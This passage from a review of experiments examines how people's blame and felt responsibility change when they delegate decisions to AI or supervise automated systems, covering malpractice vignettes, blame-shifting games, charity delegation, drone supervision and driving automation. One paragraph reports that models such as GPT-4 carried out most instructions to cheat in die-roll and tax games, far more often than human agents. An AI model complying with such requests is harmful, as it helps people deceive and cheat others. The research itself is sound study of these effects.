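| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its "all clear" is wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

An AI that made the same mistake did little by itself to excuse the radiologist. With roughly 260 people in each group, the drop from 56% to 50% could easily be due to chance. The drop to a third is more striking. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and sympathise more with the radiologist once they learn that it doesn't. This resembles the excuse Cooper and colleagues imagined for the makers of a tumour detector, except that here it helps the doctor.

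*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. The participants, a sample meant to represent American adults, rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023.

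| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Whichever dose the doctor gave, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 points in 2023. In both years, the AI's agreement raised the rating more than giving the standard dose did. The benefit may have shrunk because people became less impressed by AI, but the second experiment also excluded a larger share of its participants, so the two samples may not be comparable. Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The physicians also thought it more reasonable to accept the AI's standard advice than to reject it.

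This could be displacement of responsibility, with jurors blaming the doctor less because they see the AI as partly to blame. It could also be ordinary reasoning about evidence. If a respected tool recommended the same dose, the choice was probably not reckless, and a second opinion from a colleague might have helped the doctor just as much. Neither experiment included a human adviser or measured how much participants blamed the AI, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

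Either way, a doctor who suspects that the AI is wrong has a legal reason to go along with it. Tobia and colleagues point out that the doctor has to weigh this against the chance of harming the patient, since overruling bad advice may prevent the lawsuit altogether. They also note that real jurors would hear from opposing medical experts, and that most malpractice claims settle before a jury sees them. But lawyers settle partly by guessing what a jury would do. If jurors would excuse a radiologist because the AI missed the bleed too, the defense will offer the patient less, and the patient can recover the difference only by proving a case against the hospital or the company that made the AI.

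## Experiments in which people delegate real choices to an AI

Economists who study responsibility prefer watching what people do with money to asking them for ratings. Participants in their experiments keep what they take, and the people they wrong can sometimes punish them. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, used this method to test whether people can escape blame by handing a decision to someone else. Later experiments with AI build on this one, which did not involve AI.

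Groups of four students in Zurich divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, while an unfair split gave players A and B 9 each and the other two players 1 each. Player A could choose a split or pass the choice to B. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group.

| What happened | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
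|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A passed the choice to B, who chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |

Passing the choice on moved most of the punishment to B. Players in A's position seem to have expected this, because 56% delegated when punishment was possible and only 17% when it wasn't. Delegating also earned A the most, an average of 5.93 points after punishment, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one.

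Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring each player's responsibility by how much their move raised the chance of the unfair split. 17% of A players chose the unfair split, 56% delegated, and 40% of the B players who got the choice were unfair. Before anyone moves, the chance of an unfair split is therefore 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or 0.394. If A delegates, it rises to 0.40, and if B then chooses the unfair split, it rises to 1. A has contributed 0.006 of a total rise of 0.606, which is about 1% of the responsibility, and B has the other 99%. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on how unequal the outcome was or how unkind each player meant to be. However, a quarter of the points that punishers deducted came from A, which is more than A's share under the formula.

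The formula assigns no responsibility to chance, which matters if the delegate is a machine. In another version of the experiment, A could delegate to a computerised die that chose the unfair split 40% of the time. When the die chose that split, A lost 2.98 points to punishment, compared with 4.64 when A chose it directly. B, who had no say, lost 0.68. With a human delegate, the total punishment of A and B was about the same as when A chose, so the blame had moved from one person to the other. With the die, the total fell by about a quarter because some of A's blame disappeared instead of moving to B. The concern is that the same could happen when people delegate to a lending model.

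Unlike a die, an AI can seem to make a choice. In a follow-up by Oexl and Grossman (2013), players punished an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes, but not one who could only start a random draw. People may therefore shift blame more easily to an AI that appears to decide than to one that appears to pick at random.

### A net for one child or vitamins for seven

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested whether people would rather delegate a moral decision to an AI or to another person. Their two studies had 5,639 participants. By default, the researchers would donate $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria. Participants could switch this to a $7 donation to give vitamin A to seven children. Neither choice affected their pay, and the researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

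Participants could choose a charity themselves or delegate the decision, in which case they would never learn which charity got the money. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either another participant or an AI as the possible delegate. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of people who had decided for themselves, but participants knew nothing about how it worked. In the second study, some participants only imagined the donation.

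| | Delegated to a person | Delegated to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (800 people, mostly students) | 6.75% | 17% |
| Study 2 (Germans and Americans) | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Study 2, real donation | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| Study 2, imaginary donation | 20.7% | 25.9% |

Most people made the decision themselves, but in every comparison people delegated to the AI more often than to a person, even though people usually say they don't want machines to make moral decisions. Participants may have wanted to avoid burdening a stranger, so Hüholt and Szech tested another 592 people and told some of them that the stranger had already decided and would not have to do anything. Delegation to a person barely changed (11.6% against 11%), while 18.6% delegated to the AI.

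When the donation was real rather than imaginary, people were less willing to leave the choice to another person and more willing to leave it to an AI. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people feel a duty to decide for themselves if the alternative is someone just like them, whereas an AI seems to offer a different way of deciding. They also write that delegation to an AI was 40% less likely when the donation was imaginary, but that figure compares the change in delegation to an AI with the opposite change in delegation to a person. Delegation to the AI fell only from 29.7% with a real donation to 25.9% with an imaginary one.

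Nobody could punish participants for their choice of charity, and the researchers made the donations whatever happened. So avoiding punishment, the motive that Bartling and Fischbacher found, can't explain these results. If participants were avoiding anything, it was their own discomfort. People who found the decision very difficult delegated much more often than people who found it very easy (41% against 17% in the second study).

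### Whether delegating lowers felt responsibility

After deciding, participants in the second study rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted to be responsible, how responsible they felt, and how strong a moral obligation they felt to make the decision. Averaging the three ratings gives these results:

| Delegate on offer | Decided themselves | Delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 3.97 | 3.21 | −0.76 |
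| An AI | 4.13 | 3.13 | −1.00 |

People who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower than people who decided for themselves, and this difference was 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. Most of the extra 0.24 points came from people who turned the AI down, who rated themselves as more responsible than people who turned down a human delegate. People who delegated to an AI and people who delegated to a person differed by only 0.08 points, so the result is little evidence that an AI relieves people of more responsibility than a person does.

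These results are also correlational, because participants chose for themselves whether to delegate. Some might have delegated because they never saw the donation as theirs to decide, in which case delegating would not have reduced their sense of responsibility. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that they can't tell which came first.

The researchers did randomly assign the type of delegate, so it is safer to compare everyone who was offered an AI with everyone who was offered a person. Weighting the averages in the table by the share of people who delegated gives 3.85 for the group offered an AI and 3.83 for the group offered a person. If delegating had caused the full differences in the table, the AI group would have averaged about 0.14 points lower, since more of its members delegated and each would have had a larger drop in felt responsibility. Much of the difference in the table therefore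 probably reflects who chose to delegate. Turning down an AI might also make people feel more responsible, which would hide a real fall among those who delegated. Either way, there is no sign that offering people an AI made them feel less responsible on average.

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, avoided self-selection by assigning people to decide either alone or with a partner. Their 399 participants played a game with two options. The fair option gave everyone €10, and the selfish one gave €12 to whoever was deciding and €2 to a recipient. When the decision was shared, the selfish option went through only if both partners chose it. The partner was either a person or a computer, and participants knew that the computer chose selfishly as often as people had in earlier sessions.

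On a scale from 0 to 100, people with a human partner felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome than people who decided alone, and people with a computer partner felt about 16 points less responsible. The 2.35-point difference between the computer and human partners was not significant, with a confidence interval from 8.9 points less to 4.2 points more responsibility with the computer. The researchers report this as finding no effect, which is easy to misread as meaning that people felt just as responsible with a computer partner as when they decided alone.

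Part of that fall was reasonable, since a person who needs a partner's agreement to be selfish has less control over the outcome.

Kirchkamp and Strobel expected people to feel more responsible when deciding with a computer than with another person, because a computer cannot share responsibility. One of their three measures supports this. When a computer decided in the partner's place, another participant still collected the partner's pay but had no say. People felt 18.7 points more responsible for that participant's pay than for the pay of a human partner who also decided. This may be because the participant without a say depended on them more, rather than because they saw the computer as unable to share responsibility. The third measure, responsibility for the recipient's pay, did not differ significantly whether the partner was a computer or a person.

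People who felt less responsible did not clearly behave worse. Selfish choices were somewhat more common with either kind of partner, but not significantly, and feelings of guilt hardly differed. With only about 60 deciders in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers have also changed how they describe the results. Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported "a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility" in a conference abstract, although data collection had already finished in November 2016. They may have meant the difference between deciding alone and sharing the decision, or the difference in responsibility for the partner's pay, both of which the 2018 paper reports as significant.

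### "The AI will decide better"

In the first donation study, Hüholt and Szech offered each kind of delegate to 400 people; 27 delegated to a person and 68 to the AI. The researchers asked participants to explain their decisions in their own words, and some gave more than one reason.

| Reason for delegating | To a person | To an AI |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate would decide better | 1 (4%) | 30 (44%) |
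| The decision was difficult, or they had no clear preference | 14 (52%) | 22 (32%) |
| They wanted to hand over responsibility | 12 (44%) | 13 (19%) |
| They had too little information | 5 (19%) | 7 (10%) |

Almost the same number of people in both groups, 12 and 13 out of 400, said they delegated to hand over responsibility. The percentage giving this reason was lower when the delegate was an AI because more people delegated to it, and many of these additional people said it would make a better decision.

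This answer was so common for at least two reasons. Participants could give it only when they delegated to the AI, since a randomly chosen stranger was no more likely than they were to know which charity was better. It is also more respectable than admitting to wanting to avoid responsibility. In the second study, where participants ticked reasons on a list, those making an imaginary donation were more willing to say that they wanted to hand over responsibility.

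Hüholt and Szech think many of these participants sincerely believed what they said, but because it suited them. A self-serving belief about an AI's ability lets someone avoid a hard choice and still feel they did the right thing. To test for such beliefs, they asked everyone in the second study, including people who had been offered only a human delegate, to rate from 1 to 5 how well an AI can make moral decisions.

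| Delegate on offer | Imaginary donation | Real donation |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| An AI | 2.63 | 2.81 |

People thought better of AI when they could delegate to one, and better still when the donation was real. If participants had only been reporting opinions they already held, random assignment should have made all four averages about the same. These differences are stronger evidence than the responsibility ratings, because they don't depend on comparing people who delegated with people who didn't.

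The effect is small, and even the highest average is below the midpoint of the scale. It could also arise without self-deception. Participants in the real condition read that a university was about to let an AI decide where a donation went, and they may have given higher ratings because they assumed the university wouldn't use a bad AI. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling all participants that an AI will make real donations for some people, and then letting only half of them delegate.

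A supervisor would struggle to spot a self-serving belief of this kind. A loan officer who says that the model predicts repayment better than people do may be right, in which case relying on it is sensible. But an officer who was mainly relieved not to have to decide would probably say the same thing. It may help if people know how the system works. Kirchkamp and Strobel told participants exactly how their computer chose, so participants had little reason to imagine that it was wise. Sharing the decision with it lowered felt responsibility for the outcome about as much as sharing it with a person did. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that openness made the difference.

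People can also be drawn to using an AI when it has no better judgement to offer. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) gave people $10 to divide between themselves and a recipient. They could involve ChatGPT, which carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Involving ChatGPT made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% did so, and they gave the recipient significantly less money. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program followed the same steps, to separate the effect of seeing the AI as an agent from the effect of having any software in between.

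People who planned to keep more money may have been more likely to involve ChatGPT. However, Tontrup and Sprigman found that people who generally care more about others' interests were more likely to involve it, which would be surprising if it mainly attracted greedy people. Their explanation is that generous people feel worse about keeping the money and so have more to gain from sharing the responsibility. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. As with the donations, either could have caused the other.

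### Telling a machine to cheat without saying so

People have plausible deniability when they can claim, with some chance of being believed, that they did not know about or intend what happened. The person they need to convince can be themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine's controls give them this deniability.

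Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Some participants made the report themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it.

| Method | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | Entered each result | 95% |
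| Writing rules | Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Choosing training data | Picked example reports that were honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest | About 50% |
| Setting a goal | Turned a seven-step dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In the first study, with 597 people, everyone assigned to a program had to use it. In the second, with 801 people, those assigned to a program could report the rolls themselves instead, and about half did. The two studies had very similar results. Because the first study assigned people to a method at random, the differences in honesty can't be due to dishonest people choosing to delegate.

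The scoring somewhat overstates dishonesty among people who used the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who left it near the middle without much thought was scored as a partial cheat, while someone writing rules had to enter at least one false number to count as a cheat. But Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the size of the reported rolls, so the scoring cannot fully explain the result.

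Plausible deniability explains the differences between the three programs fairly well. Someone who turns a dial towards profit has not told the machine to lie, whereas someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has. But deniability does not explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules, since the lie is just as explicit in a rule as in a false report. The researchers had not expected this fall. Perhaps people find it easier to write a dishonest rule once than to lie repeatedly while looking at each roll.

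Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people in the second study would delegate if they could use training data or a dial, but about half delegated with each program. People seem to have taken advantage of vague controls when they were given them, but not to have sought them out for deniability.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI chatbot. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. They did not ask the chatbot for significantly more cheating than they asked the human for. A fourth study used a game in which people had to declare earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. People meant the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

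When the form of instruction was the same, it made little difference whether the agent was a human or a machine. Cheating increased more with controls that people rarely use with human agents. A manager cannot set an employee to "maximize profit" with a dial, though a vague sales target may work similarly. This is why Köbis and colleagues advise against controls that let people claim they did not know what the machine would do.

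These experiments don't show directly that people felt less responsible. The researchers measured what people reported or told an agent to report. At the end they also asked participants how responsible and how guilty they felt, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview, Zoe Rahwan said the results suggest that people have a moral compass, and that delegating to AI makes it easier to ignore. She is inferring this from how participants behaved. Someone could set the dial to profit, feel entirely responsible, and not care much about taking 25 cents from a research budget.

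*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, also reports how often the agents obeyed. Human agents followed 42% of the instructions to cheat fully on the die rolls, and GPT-4 followed 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. The models tested, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, so their results are not a guide to current systems. The human results are of more lasting interest. Most human agents did not fully comply, although complying would have earned them more. A colleague who is asked to cheat may question the request and so remind the person asking that the decision is theirs, a reminder that is lost when a machine simply obeys.

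### Whether other people are fooled

Delegating to a machine would be especially useful to wrongdoers if the people they harmed then demanded less from them. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl tested this in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022) with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved ten picture puzzles, then chose whether another participant's bonus would depend on their own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was another person for some participants and, for others, an algorithm that made as many mistakes as people did.

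The participant whose bonus was at stake could add up to €4 to the decider's pay or take up to €4 away. They set an amount in advance for each possible case. These are the average adjustments in euro cents:

| Delegate on offer and outcome | Decider used own answers | Decider delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, no bonus | +72.9 | +82.6 | 9.7 |
| Machine, no bonus | +85.3 | +129.6 | 44.3 |
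| Person, bonus | +202.8 | +209.4 | 6.6 |
| Machine, bonus | +237.8 | +270.0 | 32.2 |

Only the difference of 44.3 cents was statistically significant (p = .041). Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine may help people evade punishment, whereas delegating to a person does not. "Punishment" is a slightly odd word here, because the average adjustment was positive in every case. Deciders whose choice cost someone a bonus still received a smaller reward on average.

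The evidence is weaker than it looks. Feier and colleagues did not test whether the 44.3 cents for delegating to a machine differed from the 9.7 cents for delegating to a person. Their p-values imply a standard error of about 27 cents for the gap between the two, so it could easily be chance. Delegating to a machine also went with a larger reward when things went well. A failure cost deciders 152.5 cents if they had used their own answers and 140.4 cents if they had delegated to the machine. Participants may have liked the decision to use the algorithm rather than excused its failures.

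In an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, as reported by Kirchkamp and Strobel, impartial observers instead rewarded people more for delegating to a person than to a computer, whatever the outcome. In the later experiment, the judges had their own bonus at stake, and the task involved recognising images, which people might expect a machine to fail at. Either difference could have affected the results, but neither experiment shows which one did.

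The results for human delegates seem to contradict Bartling and Fischbacher, who found that delegating to a person spared the delegator most of the punishment, but the experiments differed in two ways. Bartling and Fischbacher's players chose whether to be greedy, while the puzzle solvers could only make mistakes. Their punishers could also take points from the delegate, whereas people in the puzzle experiment could adjust only the decider's pay, so a disappointed participant had nobody else to hold to account. That is closer to the position of an applicant rejected by a lending model.

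The deciders delegated to the machine 56% of the time and to a person 46% of the time, which is not a significant difference. If machines do offer protection, the deciders did not take advantage of it. Those who thought they had made more mistakes in the puzzles were more likely to delegate, which was reasonable and probably good for the person whose bonus depended on the task.

### Small sums and single decisions

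Real stakes can change an experiment's results. The share of people who delegated to an AI was 5 percentage points higher than the share who delegated to a person when the donation was imaginary, and 14 points higher when it was real. People were more reluctant to delegate to another person when the decision was real. Using only imaginary donations would have hidden this reluctance and made the preference for the AI look much weaker. Scenario experiments involve only imaginary choices, so they may not detect similar effects.

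Real stakes also let researchers compare what people feel with what they do. Kirchkamp and Strobel found that sharing a decision lowered felt responsibility but could not show that it changed behaviour. Köbis and colleagues found large changes in behaviour but no clear pattern in how responsible people felt. Hüholt and Szech measured both delegation and felt responsibility, but delegating to their AI did not make the donation any worse. None of these experiments shows an AI lowering someone's felt responsibility and that person then taking less care.

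The stakes were also small. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls, and the donations were worth $5 or $7. Larger sums would increase the temptation to use an AI as cover, but they would also make the harm harder to ignore, so the results could change in either direction. Participants mostly harmed either strangers they would never meet or a research budget.

Most participants also made their decision only once, which may hide what people learn with practice. Bartling and Fischbacher had some groups play their game ten times. Players delegated in 53% of cases in the first five rounds and 66% in the last five, and the punishers still blamed mainly the delegate. The delegates were people, but something similar could happen with machines. The puzzle solvers had only one attempt and did not exploit the machine, but a loan officer who sends refusals every day has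 time to learn which explanations customers accept.

Perhaps the most important omission from these experiments is any contract or professional rule requiring participants to decide for themselves. The researchers presented delegation as a legitimate option, so the experiments measure how willingly people delegate decisions when they are free to do so. Participants also had nothing left to do once they had delegated, whereas the manager in the lending case still has to check the model every quarter.

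## Experiments with people supervising an automated system

Supervisors watch a system while it runs and are supposed to step in when it goes wrong. *Don't blame me*, by Cedric Faas and colleagues, tests how responsible people feel when an AI limits what they can do at that moment.

The 274 participants watched ten videos of a self-flying delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound announced an emergency, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, six possible actions appeared, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. Each participant had the same number left to choose from in every video, either six, four, two or one. The AI was simulated, and in the first nine videos it always left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so everyone had at least one crash to judge. Participants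 then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with only one action available felt less responsible than people in any other group. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another. The table shows how much of the variation in participants' ranked scores is explained by the number of available actions, calculated from the paper's test statistics.

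| What the researchers measured | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the crash | 36% |
| Having caused the crash or been able to prevent it | 21% |
| Having foreseen or understood the crash | 7% |
| The system's responsibility | 4% |
| The developer's responsibility | No significant effect |
| Accuracy in the first nine videos | 47% |

The people who felt least responsible also performed best, because the only button they could press was the correct one. More surprisingly, people who could choose between two actions were no more accurate than people who had six, although random guessing would have been right half the time with two actions and a sixth of the time with six.

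This difference in accuracy could explain part of the gap in felt responsibility. People with a choice had crashed more drones before they answered the questionnaire, and some may have been thinking of those crashes when they accepted responsibility for "the crash".

### Where the responsibility went

If responsibility had moved from the supervisor to another party, the supervisor's rating should have fallen and the other party's should have risen. Participants rated each party separately, so this shift would have been easy to see.

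There is little evidence that responsibility moved to the AI. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgements of the AI and its developer did not change between conditions, but in their results they report a significant difference in judgements of "the system" between people who had one action and people who had six. They don't state in the written results which group gave the higher rating. If people with one action held the system more responsible, some responsibility may have moved to it, but the number of actions explains 36% of the variation in people's ratings of themselves and only 4% in their ratings of the system. If they held it less responsible, there was no transfer to the AI. Either way, most of the change seems to be that people felt less responsible without clearly holding anyone else more responsible.

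When supervisors feel less responsible without holding anyone else responsible, the loss resembles Bartling and Fischbacher's finding that some of the punishment disappeared when players delegated to a die. It does not quite fit Bandura's idea of displacement, which needs another party to hold responsible. An organisation may also find such a loss harder to notice than a shift of responsibility to someone else. A supervisor who thinks the developer is responsible might at least call the developer, but one who only feels less responsible has no reason to call anybody.

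Participants may also have assigned responsibility to a party they were not asked to rate. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about the organisation that deploys the drone or employs the supervisor. A participant with only one button could reasonably think that whoever designed the job was responsible for the crash, but the questionnaire would have recorded only that they rated their own responsibility lower.

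Across the conditions, participants held the AI and its developer about equally responsible. Faas and colleagues take this as a sign that people treated the AI as a moral agent. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the statement "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone", which participants may have meant only causally, as many of Friedman and Millett's students seem to have done.

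### Whether they were right to feel less responsible

Most philosophical accounts hold people responsible for a bad outcome only if they contributed to it and understood enough about what they were doing. By that test, participants who had only one action available judged their situation correctly. They could press the button or reject it, and rejecting it could not save the drone. They also rated themselves as less of a cause of the crash and less able to foresee it, which fits an honest assessment better than an excuse.

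In the tenth video, though, nobody could have prevented the crash. People with six actions had no more control than people with one, yet they felt more responsible. If either group was mistaken about that crash, it was the group with six actions. Their mistake would be understandable, because some of the useless actions looked plausible and they couldn't know that the others would have failed too.

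The number of available actions also made little difference to how responsible people felt. When the AI removed four of the six actions for one group, these participants still felt about as responsible as people who had all six. It seems to have mattered only that they had some choice. This is encouraging if the remaining choice is real, but a useless second button might make people feel just as responsible, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

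In the hypothetical lending case, a loan officer who cannot override the score is much like a participant who has only one button to press. But the officer can still report a strange pattern of refusals, so it would be unreasonable to feel less responsible for not reporting one.

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues report four experiments in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*. Observers blamed a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have taken control, even if the human lacked the time or ability to do so in practice. A supervisor who can only accept or reject one action might therefore feel little responsibility and still get much of the blame.

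The drone experiment does not show whether feeling less responsible makes supervisors less careful. People given only one action decided faster, but they also had fewer options to consider. They rejected the available action somewhat more often than the other groups, though only in about 3% of decisions. To test how careful they were, the researchers would have needed a video in which the AI's single suggestion was wrong and rejecting it would have saved the drone.

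### Drivers and the cars they supervise

A driver supervising a partly automated car has more at stake. Ryad Titah's article in MIT Sloan Management Review describes research in progress on what influences a driver's decision to take back control. In the first study, people who trusted the self-driving system more were less likely to stay aware of their surroundings. Drivers' sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, did not significantly affect their intention to take over in that study.

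The article in MIT Sloan Management Review suggests that an automated system may therefore encourage many users to "shun responsibility to intervene". The finding about trust gives this some support, but the finding about agency is, if anything, evidence against it. If drivers who feel in control are no more willing to intervene than drivers who don't, weakening that feeling should not make them less willing.

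Tkiouat's doctoral thesis, *The Attentional Cost of IT Interference and Delegation* (2024), which Titah co-supervised, includes a survey on the same subject. It may come from the same project, but its results differ. With help from Quebec's public vehicle insurer, Tkiouat surveyed 1,665 drivers whose cars had at least lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. Drivers with a stronger sense of agency were less likely to use the automation when they were not alert. The relationship was statistically clear but tiny, with a standardised coefficient of −0.10, where 0 means no relationship. Reading, using a phone or doing other things while the car drove itself predicted inattentive use much more strongly (0.33).

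Drivers who trusted the system more also rated their own awareness as higher, the opposite of what the article reports. Tkiouat suspects they overestimated it, which is plausible because people who have stopped paying attention are unlikely to notice what they have missed. This survey also can't show that feeling in control makes drivers more careful, since careful drivers may keep more control.

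Supervisors may become less attentive even if their sense of responsibility doesn't change. In a driving simulator, Tkiouat found that people became less engaged over time when they were only asked to watch the road. Shorter requests to watch, followed by a turn at the wheel, kept them more engaged. Watching a machine that rarely needs help is dull, so a manager who has read many uneventful quarterly reports may skim the next one and still feel fully responsible for it.

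### The judged gap between an act and its effect

Surveys measure the sense of agency by asking people about it, but the answer is often obvious. *Sense of Agency*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of asking "Did you do that?" when someone presses a switch and the light comes on. Researchers therefore also use indirect measures, the most widely used of which is intentional binding. In 2002, the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that people judge a voluntary act and its effect to be closer together in time than they really are. When the movement is involuntary, people judge the gap to be longer than it is.

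In a typical experiment, someone presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. A person who underestimates it, for example by judging 800 milliseconds to be 730, shows binding. The shorter the estimate, the stronger the sense of agency is supposed to be. People are unlikely to adjust their estimates to look good, because few know what the estimates measure.

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) applied the method to people supervising an aircraft in a simulator. According to the review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, participants had to steer the aircraft out of a conflict by choosing a new heading, entering it and pressing a button to carry it out. The researchers varied how much of this procedure was automated, using four levels. The more the system did, the longer participants judged the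 gap to be between pressing the button and learning that the manoeuvre had worked. Participants' reports of their own agency were related to the binding measure, so the direct and indirect methods seemed to be measuring much the same thing.

People's sense of agency may change more gradually with their degree of control than felt responsibility did in the drone experiment. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had the most options, weaker when they had fewer, and weakest when they had only one. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), people's ratings of their own agency also fell as a robot took over more of a task.

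### When the two measures disagree

More recent experiments have found that the time gap people judge between an action and its result can differ from what they say about having caused that result. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had people press a key. A computer voice then said "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. Sometimes the player chose the direction, and sometimes the computer picked one at random. The 47 people in the analysis showed binding between their key press and the voice, but not between the voice and the movement, whoever had chosen the direction. When asked directly, players mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction, and mostly denied it if they hadn't.

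The players' direct answers were correct, but the same cannot be said of the binding measure here. Didion and colleagues conclude that people do not instinctively feel agency over the final outcome of an instruction to a computer. But the second gap began with the computer's voice, so nobody judged the time between their own key press and the movement. The researchers also adjusted the estimates for the length of each gap. Estimates adjusted this way average about zero, so if one gap comes out short, the other more or less has to come out long. They report a similar pattern without the adjustment, but the safest conclusion is that binding was weaker for the movement than for the voice.

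In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), the two measures moved in opposite directions. Participants tried to stop a growing circle before it turned red and cost them the most points, either alone or with "Bobby", an artificial partner that could also stop it. A second experiment added a condition in which Bobby only watched. The analysis left out trials in which participants did not stop the circle themselves.

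| Condition | Rated control, first experiment (1 to 100) | Rated control, second experiment | Judged gap as a share of the real gap, first experiment | Judged gap, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watching | | 69.7 | | 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

When Bobby could act, participants said they had less control, but they judged the gaps to be shorter, which should mean a stronger sense of agency. The fall in rated control is the more solid result. In the second experiment, the judged gaps did not differ significantly whether Bobby only watched or could act, so it is unclear whether Bobby's power to intervene shortened them.

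The ratings also look more like an unwarranted drop than anything in the drone experiment. On these trials participants stopped the circle themselves and Bobby did nothing, yet they felt 5 to 10 points less in control because Bobby might have acted. The effect is not limited to machines, however. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis, reports that rated control fell whether people believed their partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a computer program.

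A similar split appeared among military cadets who played drone operators and decided whether to attack when civilians might be harmed. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) reports that the indirect measure of agency rose in the morally difficult situations, but that the cadets said they felt less responsible when they worked with an AI.

Researchers disagree about what binding measures. Some have found it for involuntary movements, and others have found it between events that nobody intended, as long as one seemed to cause the other. It may therefore reflect a belief about cause and effect rather than a feeling of having done something. Le and colleagues still think binding is useful if researchers compare it with a matched condition in which the participant does not act. They suggest that ratings measure how people consciously assign responsibility, while binding measures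 how strongly people link an action to its effect.

For research on felt responsibility, asking people directly seems better than measuring binding, even though people have motives to shade their answers. Binding also occurs over only about a second. It might show that a loan officer feels they caused a refusal letter to be sent, but it could hardly show whether they feel answerable for how the refusal affects the applicant over the following year.

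### Less control and more caution

People who feel less in control do not always take more risks. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), students played a game in which each pump of a balloon earned a little money and a burst balloon earned nothing. In the first experiment, students either pumped the balloon themselves or, like a supervisor, watched a computer pump it and pressed a key to stop it. On balloons that did not burst, they stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps when they pumped themselves and 14.8 when the computer pumped.

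In a second experiment, the researchers varied how much say students had in starting the pumping. With more automation, students felt less in control and took less risk, and their weaker sense of agency statistically accounted for the whole effect on risk. This result fits poorly with the argument that people who feel less in control will take less care.

Students who took less risk were not necessarily taking more care. If every bursting point was equally likely in the first experiment, the best place to stop was around the 22nd pump, so the extra caution probably cost them money. They may also have stopped early because the computer pumped every 0.3 seconds without pausing for them to think. And the students were risking their own money, whereas if the bank's manager skips a check, the applicants can bear the loss.

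## Surveys, interviews and real incidents in organisations

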